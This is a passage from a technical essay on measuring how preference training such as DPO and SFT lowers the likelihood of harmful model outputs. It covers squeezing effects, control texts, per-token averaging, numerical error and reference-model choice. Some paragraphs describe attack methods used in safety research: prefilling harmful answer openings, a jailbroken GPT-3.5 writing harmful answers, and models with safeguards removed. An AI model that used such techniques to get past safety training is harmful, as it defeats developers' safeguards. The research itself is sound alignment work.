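Many off-policy texts are already extremely improbable before training, but DPO can still lower their log-probability by tens of nats because its loss depends only on log-ratios. Lowering a rejected response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 10⁻¹¹, although only the second change could affect what users see.

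The DPO loss can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a chosen response that starts with a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, as long as the chosen response's probability doesn't also vanish. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) calculates how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in either probability. The ratio of the loss's sensitivity to the rejected response to its sensitivity to the chosen one equals the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's. When the rejected response is a thousand times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is therefore a thousand times more sensitive to the same small change in its probability.

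DPO's pressure weakens slowly as the gap between the log-ratios widens. At β = 0.1, it still has 54% of its initial strength when the gap reaches 10 nats, and about a tenth at 30 nats.

Lowering the probability of an already improbable response also changes the probabilities of unrelated texts. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from the softmax function. When an update lowers the log-probability of one token, it reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. Nearly all of the increase therefore goes to the token that was already the most probable. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, the other tokens become less probable even though their scores have risen slightly.

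A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show this. The table gives the result of one large update (step size 1, applied directly to the scores), first against the least probable token and then against the most probable one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0210 |
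| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down token 4 lowers its probability by less than 0.001, but tokens 2 and 3 lose more than half of theirs, and token 1 gains all the probability that the other three lose. In a real model, token 1 could be the first word of a refusal or of a harmful answer. If the model usually complies with a request, pushing down an improbable harmful text could make it even more likely to comply.

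To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from one of two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of responses from various models. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and several kinds of unrelated text. None of these became more likely during DPO.

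They then checked where the probability had gone. At each position in the chosen response, they took the model's most likely token, given the response up to that point. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. So the model was giving much more probability to its top tokens, while every other text they tracked became less likely.

It is less clear why this happens in DPO, which raises the likelihood of one response while lowering that of another. If both updates apply at the same point in a text and are equally strong, their effects on all other tokens cancel. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points out that the updates stop cancelling once the responses diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the updates share a context at the first differing word but act on different contexts after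 it. He tested this on a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Upward updates alone made its predictions flatter, while paired upward and downward updates made them more concentrated. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that the downward updates make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

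Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* against explaining a whole training run by the effects of a single update. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and calculated, at various points in training, whether the push against rejected responses was moving the model toward the answers it gave at the end. For new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, they found no clear effect, and most of the movement came from the push toward chosen responses. This is a good reason to doubt that squeezing determines which answers a model ends up giving, but it doesn't contradict Ren and Sutherland's direct measurements showing that unrelated texts lose probability.

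### What changes with on-policy pairs

The last column of the four-token table shows why on-policy text behaves differently. Pushing down a token that the model often chooses frees up probability for all the others, so none of them becomes less likely. A long response sampled from the reference model is extremely improbable as a whole, but most of its tokens are likely, and the softmax function operates on one token at a time.

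This protection wears off if training continues with the same responses, because their tokens become less likely over time. Yan and colleagues showed this with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, which was meant to represent on-policy data. At first the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later both became less likely, and the probability moved to two responses that had never appeared in the training pairs. For off-policy data, Yan and colleagues used a starting probability of 0.02, which leaves less time before the rejected responses approach zero.

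In this toy model the probability went to unseen responses, while in Ren and Sutherland's experiments it went to the tokens the model already found most likely. The two results are compatible, since a model's most likely response may not be in the training data. But neither result shows whether the responses that gained probability are safe, and scoring the rejected responses wouldn't show this either.

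### When unrelated texts fall just as far

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic-HH and found that the log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats. In the same run, chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and unrelated texts fell by 27.55 nats, slightly more than the rejected responses that DPO was meant to suppress.

The "unrelated" group mixes answers to other prompts, random English sentences, and texts with their words scrambled. Elsewhere in the paper, Mouiche and Bahi give a fall of 24.76 nats for "the remainder of the distribution", without defining the phrase. The figure is presumably another average over some set of texts. It can't be the fall in the total probability of all remaining answers, which could drop that far only if a handful of texts held almost all the probability. Whatever the figure covers, the fall is about as large as that of the rejected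 responses.

The fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is probably a case of likelihood displacement, and similar pairs are again the likely cause. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, quote a pair from UltraFeedback in which both responses are the single word "Female." For Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, they calculated that an update against the rejected response would also lower the likelihood of the chosen one in 71.4% of test pairs. After DPO, the average log-probability of both types of response had fallen on test data as well, so memorization of the training texts does not fully explain the fall.

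Mouiche and Bahi also tested several variants of DPO that limit this kind of damage. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, gives less weight to the rejected response. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO pulls both log-ratios toward fixed targets. Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, reduces the push on a rejected response once its tokens are improbable. The last column of the table shows the change in rejected texts minus the change in unrelated ones.

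| Method | Rejected responses (nats) | Unrelated texts (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −26.35 | −27.55 | +1.20 |
| DPO-Shift | −25.40 | −25.07 | −0.33 |
| IPO | −9.43 | −7.82 | −1.61 |
| Cal-DPO | −6.74 | −3.02 | −3.72 |
| Gate-DPO | −7.31 | −1.42 | −5.89 |

Judged by the first column alone, ordinary DPO suppresses rejected responses far more than Gate-DPO does. Relative to unrelated texts, it doesn't suppress them at all, and Gate-DPO has the largest effect of the five. (The table uses the version of Gate-DPO that looks at a response's average token probability. A second version, which looks at its least likely tokens, gives a difference of −3.74.)

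The exact numbers vary between runs. In a separate set of runs with the same model and amount of training, Mouiche and Bahi report that DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by 4.84 nats, not 11.90. The results also depend strongly on the model. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the rejected responses by 30.47 nats in Qwen-0.5B and 10.45 nats in Qwen1.5-7B, but only 0.88 nats in LLaMA-7B.

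Some further evidence suggests that the squeezing effect causes unrelated texts to lose probability. Ren and Sutherland tried fine-tuning a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Other texts then lost probability more slowly. When Mouiche and Bahi did the same with Pythia-410M, the log-probability of unrelated texts fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55. But that of the chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats, no less than without the extra fine-tuning, so squeezing can't be the only cause.

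Even if only rejected responses became less likely, that wouldn't necessarily mean harmful responses had. One of the Anthropic-HH prompts that Mouiche and Bahi reproduce asks for help learning to play horseshoes. The rejected response describes horseshoes as metal or plastic discs that come in different weights, which is a poor but harmless answer. Ren and Sutherland also remark that both responses are reasonably good in many pairs from the datasets they used. To measure safety with such a dataset, a researcher would first have to pick out the harmful responses.

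### Control texts

A *control text* is a harmless text that the researcher scores with the same two models, to find out how much probability texts lose for reasons unrelated to safety. Such losses are to be expected. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the average log-ratio over all of the reference model's responses, harmful or not, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\left[\log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_s)$$

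Any training that changes the model's distribution lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses, even fine-tuning on cooking recipes. The average for the reference model's harmful responses would also fall if training changed only the mix of harmful answers and left their total probability the same.

The same reasoning helps explain why chosen responses lose probability in DPO. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model. The chosen responses are then close to on-policy text for that model, so they should lose probability on average when it changes. *From r to Q* reports this pattern for Pythia-2.8B on a summarization task. After such fine-tuning, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO. Without it, the probability of the chosen responses stayed above its starting level.

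Harmless answers can become less likely on average even when safety training works perfectly. In the example with texts A and B, 90% of the reference model's answers are harmless, so their total probability can rise to 100% at most, a gain of 0.105 nats. If training also changes their wording enough that the resulting KL divergence exceeds 0.105 nats, the average harmless answer becomes less likely. In answers of a few hundred tokens, very little rewording is enough to exceed that threshold.

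Subtracting the fall in the log-likelihood of control texts from the fall for harmful texts is therefore a sensible but inexact correction. If both sets are sampled from the reference model, the difference equals the fall in the log-odds of a harmful answer, plus the KL divergence for harmful answers, minus the KL divergence for harmless ones. The correction works well only if training has changed the wording of both kinds of answer by about the same amount.

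The choice of control texts also matters. When Ren and Sutherland used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no rejected responses at all, different kinds of text changed in different ways:

- Random sequences of words lost probability throughout training.
- Rephrased versions of the chosen responses, and chosen responses from the test set, first gained probability and then lost it.
- Chosen responses to other training prompts gained probability throughout, even when paired with the wrong prompt, because the model was also learning them directly.

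Scrambled text is thus a poor control, since its likelihood can fall under almost any training. Text from the training data is also a poor control, because training can raise its likelihood directly. Mouiche and Bahi's unrelated group includes both scrambled texts and answers to other training prompts, so both problems affect their result. The rejected responses fell 14.45 nats more than the chosen ones, but DPO directly pushes the chosen responses up, so this comparison overstates the drop specific to the rejected responses. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much of the 26.35 nats is specific to the rejected responses.

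A better control would be fluent, harmless answers to the same prompts, from the same source as the harmful texts and of similar length. Neither set should appear in the training data. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the likelihood of the rejected responses fell faster than that of rephrased versions, so scoring the training texts themselves would exaggerate how much training lowers the likelihood of their content.

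### What favors off-policy texts

Off-policy texts still have advantages, because a developer can use one fixed set to compare many models. If a developer compares ten safety-trained models using harmful answers sampled from each, differences between the sets of texts get mixed up with differences between the models. With a fixed set, the developer can score all ten models, and every checkpoint of a training run, on the same texts. However, the comparison measures only how likely those particular texts are.

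A fixed set can also include harms that neither model has produced so far. An expert can write a dangerous procedure that is too rare to turn up in samples, and the developer can then see whether later training makes it more likely.

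## Whole-text log-probability and the per-token average

Teacher forcing gives one log-probability per token, and researchers usually summarize these numbers in one of two ways. The *whole-text log-probability* is their sum. The per-token average is the sum divided by the number of tokens, T:

$$\ell(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar{\ell}(y) = \frac{\ell(y)}{T}$$

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the text's likelihood. Exponentiating their average gives the *geometric mean* of the token probabilities, which is the probability each token would have if all were equally likely and the text's likelihood were unchanged.

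Suppose safety training lowers the log-probability of every token in a 200-token harmful text by 0.1 nats. The sum falls by 20 nats, so the text becomes about 500 million times less likely. The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by only 9.5%, for example from 0.500 to 0.452. Now suppose training lowers the log-probability by 15 nats in total, all of it in the first five tokens. The text becomes 3.3 million times less likely whatever its length, but the change in the per-token average depends on how much text follows those tokens.

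| Where the fall occurs | Tokens in text | Fall in sum (nats) | Fall in average (nats) | Fall in geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, 0.1 nats each | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Every token, 0.1 nats each | 500 | 50 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| First five tokens, 15 nats in all | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 26% |
| First five tokens, 15 nats in all | 500 | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |

If safety training lowers log-probability evenly across a text's tokens, the whole-text fall is larger for longer texts. When the fall is concentrated at the start, the per-token average is smaller for longer texts because the fall is divided among more tokens. Interpreting either number therefore requires knowing how long the texts are and where in them the fall occurred.

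### Why the fall may sit at the start

A refusal can usually be recognized from its first few words, and a model that has started to refuse tends to continue. Safety training can therefore change a model's behavior a lot by changing only the first few tokens of its responses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had not been safety-trained. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

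They then checked whether real safety training had produced this shortcut. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a harmful answer to each request, and the researchers compared the base and safety-trained models' next-token distributions at every position in those answers. The KL divergence between the distributions was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. When they gave the safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

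Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. In SFT, the human-written refusals start from the first words, since people wouldn't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They scored 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers with two base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both. The softmax function responds weakly to training when one token is already nearly certain, so the later tokens should change little. Their proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but the measured averages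 were around 0.5, too low for their bound to rule anything out. They present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that training mostly affects early tokens, but for a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

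However, the KL divergence between next-token distributions differs from the fall in a harmful token's log-probability. Suppose that a base model starts its answer with "Sure" half the time and with "I" (as in "I cannot") a tenth of the time, and that safety training raises the probability of "I" to 0.99. "Sure" loses 6.2 nats if its probability falls to 0.001, and 20 nats if it falls to one in a billion. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 2.23 nats in both cases, because it weights each token by its probability after training, and "Sure" has almost none left. The results of Qi and colleagues therefore show where the model's predictions changed most, but not how many nats a harmful text lost at each position.

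### Falls later in the text

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the fall in log-probability directly. They took three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions whose safety training other developers had removed, and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. On 200 unsafe responses from held-out data, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 nats per token at positions 20 to 100. Over those 81 tokens alone, this adds up to about 267 nats, or a drop in probability of about 116 orders of magnitude. A variant that presents easy pairs first and updates the reference model between stages lowered the log-probability by 9.0 nats per token.

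In the same study, ordinary DPO cut the average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests from about 85% to 23.5%, a factor of 3.6. The comparison is loose because the scored texts answered different prompts from those in the safety tests, but no plausible difference between prompts would explain a gap of more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Even the per-token figure of 3.3 nats, a factor of 27, is much larger than the change in behavior.

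These results don't necessarily contradict those of Qi and colleagues. DPO's loss includes the whole rejected response, so it lowers the probability of late tokens as well as early ones. And a token that another model wrote may have had a low probability to begin with, so its log-probability can fall by several nats without changing the KL divergence much.

The fall can also be concentrated in a few scattered tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on general preference data and calculated the log-ratio of every token. Most were between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A single token can make a response about 22,000 times less likely. The researchers suggest that very low-probability tokens dominate the gradient, because the gradient of a log-probability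 divides by the token's probability.

Models that reason before they answer have a different profile. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a method that trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and unaligned models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. When each of those models was compared with the original base model instead, the divergence was large from the first token to the last, so the profile depends on the reference model. *SAVeR²* (2026), another method for reasoning models, produced a high KL divergence from the base model throughout the responses to safety prompts, but a low one on general prompts.

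### Scoring only the opening

If most of the fall is at the start, a researcher can score only the first few tokens. In the earlier example of a 15-nat fall, the first five tokens include all 15 nats, whatever the length of the text. But if the fall is spread evenly at 0.1 nats per token, the first five tokens include only 0.5 nats. In the DPO runs of Kumar and colleagues, scoring only these tokens would miss hundreds of nats.

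The probability of a short opening can also be large enough to be meaningful by itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, adds up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings for each request to estimate how often a model starts to refuse. The sum was between 0.52 and 0.92 for five models before any harmful fine-tuning. If the list includes both an opening and a longer version of it, such as "I cannot" and "I cannot help", the sum counts some answers twice. It also misses refusals that begin with words not on the list.

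Subtracting the probability of a refusal opening from one still doesn't give the probability of harm, because the same opening can lead to different answers in different models. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers about 14% of the time after "I apologize", while their safety-trained versions never did. A score computed only on the opening doesn't measure any change safety training makes to what follows.

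### The case for averaging

A major reason to use per-token averages is to rank responses of different lengths. Each additional token multiplies a text's likelihood by a number below 1, so longer texts usually have lower likelihoods. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −22.3 and a 300-token response has −66.9. The shorter response is therefore 19 orders of magnitude more likely, although the tokens in both are equally predictable.

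Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built a training method, SimPO, that uses the average to remove this bias. It resembles DPO but has no reference model, and its reward for a response is the per-token average multiplied by a constant. If the reward were the sum, training on a pair whose chosen response is longer would have to inflate the probabilities of that response's tokens to overcome the difference in length. When the researchers stopped dividing by length, the model tended to write longer and worse responses. They also note that the average is a common way to rank candidates in *beam search*, which keeps several partial texts at each step, and options in multiple-choice tests.

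Averaging can give a sensible ranking in safety tests too. Suppose a model nearly always complies with some harmful request. A particular seven-token refusal has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a particular 300-token harmful answer has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. The summed log-probability ranks the refusal higher, by 23 orders of magnitude in probability, which might suggest that the model is safe. The geometric mean probability per token is 0.80 for the harmful answer and 0.14 for the refusal, which fits the model's behavior better.

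Im and colleagues prefer the per-token average for a different reason, its stability. Over hundreds of tokens, small changes in token probabilities compound into enormous changes in the ratio of two whole-text probabilities, which makes the ratio hard to use in a loss.

However, the argument about length bias is weaker when the researcher compares two models on the same text. Both scores then cover the same tokens, so the text's length doesn't favor either model. Length matters again when the researcher averages over many texts, because long texts can dominate the mean whole-text score. Per-token scores don't fully solve this, because a paper could use "the average fall per token" for either of two figures. For example, two texts in the table lost 15 nats each, one with 50 tokens and the other with 500. The mean of their per-token falls is 0.165 nats, but their total fall divided by their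 total number of tokens is 0.055 nats.

### Ranking a text and generating it

The exponential of the per-token average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of generating the text unless the text has only one token. If a model writes ten tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options, it can produce 1,024 different texts. Each has a probability of 1/1,024, so the probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mean is 0.5 for every text, so the geometric means add up to 512. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) also note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

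In the drunk-driving example, the probability of "Yes." fell from 0.08 to 0.00032, a factor of 250. The geometric mean fell from 0.43 to 0.068, a factor of only 6.3, the cube root of 250. Before training, the geometric mean for "Yes." was also lower than it would be for a 300-token text whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8, even though the model was almost 10²⁸ times more likely to generate "Yes." than that text. The formula that relates the harm probabilities of two models to their likelihood ratios works only with whole-text ratios. A per-token average log-probability has to be multiplied by the length of the text before it can be used in the formula, which turns it back into the whole-text log-probability.

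SimPO's success in training does not change this. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the core of SimPO from an objective that rewards a model for high-scoring and varied answers. The length normalization does not follow from that derivation, and they describe it as an empirical modification that keeps the method from exploiting length.

How much the choice matters is clear from *ranking accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues measured it for four open models after preference training:

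| Model | Per-token average | Whole-text sum |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%, so all four models do slightly better than chance with the per-token average and clearly worse than chance with the sum. This is probably because people tend to choose the longer response, and the sum favors the shorter one. In safety data, the sum can instead favor the preferred response, because a refusal is often shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with.

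Ranking accuracy also depends on the reference model. Let c be the log-probability of the rejected response under the reference model minus that of the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly by the sum if and only if its DPO loss on the pair satisfies

$$L \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

If the rejected response is 100 tokens shorter and every token has a probability of 0.8, c is 22.3 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss must then fall from 0.69 to 0.10 before the ranking flips. If c is 50 nats, the loss must fall to 0.007. Most training runs stop long before the loss gets that low. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum.

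The accuracy in DPO training logs is normally the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher *reward*, not the higher log-probability. Suppose the chosen response goes from −200 to −190 nats and the rejected one from −150 to −155. The reward ranking is now correct, but the rejected response is still 35 nats more likely. Kumar and colleagues, however, use "reward accuracy" for a comparison of plain log-probabilities. By this measure, their models trained with ordinary DPO ranked 84% to 89% of held-out pairs correctly, but they still gave harmful answers to nearly a quarter of the test requests.

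A rising ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues tracked it during DPO alongside the *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers the answers the model generates to a baseline's. Both rose while the model was close to the reference model, but later the ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Looking at the least likely tokens

Another option is to summarize a text by its least likely tokens. The second version of Gate-DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, uses the 10% quantile of a rejected response's token probabilities, which is the value that about a tenth of the tokens fall below. This helps detect very improbable tokens that an average would hide. By default, the push against the rejected response weakens around a geometric mean token probability of 0.10 in the first version and around a 10% quantile of 0.005 in the second.

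A 20-token text in which 17 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and three have 0.0001 has an unremarkable geometric mean of 0.23, but its 10% quantile is 0.0001. If the text continues for another 80 tokens at 0.9, only 3% of the tokens are improbable and the quantile rises to 0.9. In a 500-token text, a fall in the probabilities of the first five tokens would not show up in the 10% quantile. It would change the lowest token probability only if one of those five tokens became the least likely in the whole text, and a single unusual word or typo later on could prevent that.

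A quantile is more useful for finding where a change happened than for measuring likelihood because, like the average, it is not the probability of any answer. A plot of the average log-ratio at each position would show where the change happened in more detail.

### End tokens, truncation and tokenizers

Small scoring choices, such as whether to include the token that ends the response, can change the total log-probability by many nats. Including the end token gives the log-probability that the response is exactly this text, while omitting it gives the log-probability that the response begins with this text, which is at least as high. If safety training teaches a model to add a warning after everything it writes, the end token's probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.08. This would add 2.3 nats to the measured fall even if the harmful text were as likely as before.

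Truncation raises a similar problem. Researchers often cut long texts at a fixed number of tokens to save memory. The score is then the probability that a response begins with the remaining text. Adding an end token would make no sense, since the model would hardly ever stop mid-sentence. When a 500-token text is cut to 100 tokens, the total fall in log-probability drops from 50 nats to 10 if the fall is an even 0.1 nats per token. If the fall is 15 nats and occurs entirely within the first 100 tokens, the total stays the same but the average rises from 0.03 to 0.15 nats per token.

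Per-token averages also depend on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models split the same text into 200 and 250 tokens, a fall of 20 nats is 0.10 nats per token for one and 0.08 for the other. A checkpoint and its safety-trained successor normally share a tokenizer, so this mainly affects comparisons between model families. Dividing by the number of bytes instead removes the dependence on the tokenizer. If the text is 1,000 bytes long, the fall is 0.02 nats per byte for both models. A fall at the start of a text still produces a smaller per-byte score when the text is longer. Per-byte scores are also hard to compare across languages, since the usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters.

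The same string can also correspond to several token sequences. A model might write "Yes" as a single token or as "Y" followed by "es", and the probability of the string is the sum over all such sequences. Researchers normally score only the tokenizer's standard sequence, which gives a lower bound on that sum. The other sequences usually add little, but they can matter once training has made the standard one unlikely. If the standard sequence's probability falls from 0.2 to 10⁻⁸ while an alternative's stays at 10⁻⁵, the string has become about 20,000 times less likely, but scoring only the standard sequence would give a factor of 20 million.

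This can cause errors even with on-policy text. If a researcher samples an answer, saves it as text and tokenizes it again, the new tokens may differ from those the model generated. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) avoid this by passing on the token IDs instead of the text.

### Numerical error over long texts

Two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text even when they run the same model. Developers often generate text with a fast *inference engine* such as vLLM and compute log-probabilities with separate training software. Both usually store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that one program may round an intermediate result to BF16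 while another keeps it at higher precision. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, which can change with the number of texts a program processes at once.

The discrepancy is tiny for most tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap between two programs running Qwen3-1.7B, but the largest gaps in a batch were close to 1 nat for a single token. At one position in a sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

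The gaps add up over a long text. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated answers to mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, then scored them with the same weights in training software. The difference in whole-text log-probability grew with answer length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

The total error grows more slowly with length if the per-token errors partly cancel. If each token has a random error of 0.01 nats, positive or negative, a 1,000-token text has a typical error of about 0.3 nats. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 10 nats. Neither error matters much when the log-probability falls by 267 nats, but a 10-nat error would make the measurement useless for the DPO run of Menezes and colleagues, where harmful answers fell by 1.8 nats.

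The simplest precaution is to score both models with the same software, number format and batch size. Li and colleagues found that the numerical difference between two programs stayed roughly constant over 40 training steps, so part of the error may cancel when both scores come from the same program. A researcher can also score the reference model twice, once with each program or batch size in use. The true log-ratio between those two scores is zero, so the measured log-ratio is an estimate of the numerical error.

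## Which model counts as "before"

Suppose a pretrained base model gives harmful answers to a certain request 10% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on helpful demonstrations raises this to 40%, because the model learns to answer requests it used to ramble about. Safety training then lowers it to 0.4%. Harmful answers are 100 times less likely than at the SFT checkpoint, but only 25 times less likely than in the base model. A paper could correctly report either number as the reduction.

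### Log-ratios add up along the chain

For any one text, the log-ratio between the safety-trained model and the base model is the sum of the log-ratios of the steps in between:

$$\log\frac{\pi_s(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_s(y \mid x)}{\pi_m(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_m(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_b is the base model, π_m the SFT checkpoint and π_s the safety-trained model. Moving the start from the SFT checkpoint to the base model changes the total by exactly what SFT did to the text. Harm probabilities follow the same rule:

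| Step | Harm probability | Reduction factor | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 10% to 40% | 0.25 | +1.39 nats |
| SFT to safety-trained | 40% to 0.4% | 100 | −4.61 nats |
| Base to safety-trained | 10% to 0.4% | 25 | −3.22 nats |

As percentages, the reductions from the SFT checkpoint and from the base model are 99% and 96%, which sound almost the same.

The choice of "before" model can determine whether harmful text appears to have become less likely or more likely. Suppose a harmful text has a log-probability of −180 nats under the base model, −160 after SFT and −175 after safety training. Safety training has made the text about 3.3 million times less likely than it was after SFT, but it is still about 150 times more likely than under the base model.

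Average log-ratios add up across steps only if every step uses the same texts. If a researcher scores the base model's harmful answers for the first step and the SFT checkpoint's for the second, each average contains its own KL divergence, and the two generally don't sum to the divergence for the whole chain.

### Five possible reference models

| Reference model | Question the comparison answers | What else differs |
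|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | What did all the training after pretraining do? | Instruction following, style and length of answers |
| SFT checkpoint | What did the later stages add? | Any training for helpfulness in those stages |
| Checkpoint just before safety training | What did the safety stage do? | The effects of further training of any kind |
| Helpful-only version, trained without refusals | What if the developer had left out the refusals? | A separate training run with different data |
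| Released model with its safeguards removed | How much harmful behavior do the safeguards hold back? | Side effects of the removal |

A base model may give few harmful answers only because it has trouble with the chat format, so a low rate doesn't show that the model is cautious. In tests by Qi and colleagues, though, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to most harmful requests.

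Starting from the base model also leaves out safety work that came before it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) counts removing documents about biological weapons from the pretraining data as a safeguard. If such filtering makes a dangerous answer a thousand times less likely, the base model already has the lower probability, and a comparison that starts there won't show the reduction.

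If the SFT checkpoint is the "before" model, the measured improvement depends heavily on whether the demonstrations included refusals. Menezes and colleagues got their model to refuse nearly all harmful requests with SFT alone. If they had then applied DPO and measured from the SFT checkpoint, they would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

If safety training is a separate stage, the checkpoint just before it seems like the obvious choice. Menezes and colleagues instead mixed refusals with helpful answers and general examples in one dataset, so their run has no checkpoint at which the model had learned everything except to refuse.

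Even when safety training is a separate stage, some of the change may come from the extra training rather than from the safety data. A developer can check this by training a second copy of the same checkpoint for just as long on harmless data. Suppose the probability of a harmful response falls from 40% to 0.4% with the safety data and from 40% to 20% with the harmless data. The total reduction is then a factor of 100, but the safety data account for only a factor of 50.

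A helpful-only version comes closest to showing what the model would have been like without refusals. But it may have had extra training to comply with harmful requests, which would make it more likely to respond harmfully than a model that was never trained on refusals. The term is also ambiguous, because *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a web page by the research organization FAR.AI, uses "helpful-only" for released models whose safeguards someone has removed.

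### How SFT raises responses that DPO later pushes down

SFT can make harmful texts more likely even if none of them are in its training data. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and was sometimes higher than that of the chosen ones. The researchers explain that the SFT loss does not penalize rejected responses, and the model is learning a dialogue style that both kinds of response share.

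Ren followed SFT for longer, over several passes through 5,000 examples. The rejected responses, like the other fluent texts described earlier, first gained log-probability and then lost it. He explains this by two opposing effects:

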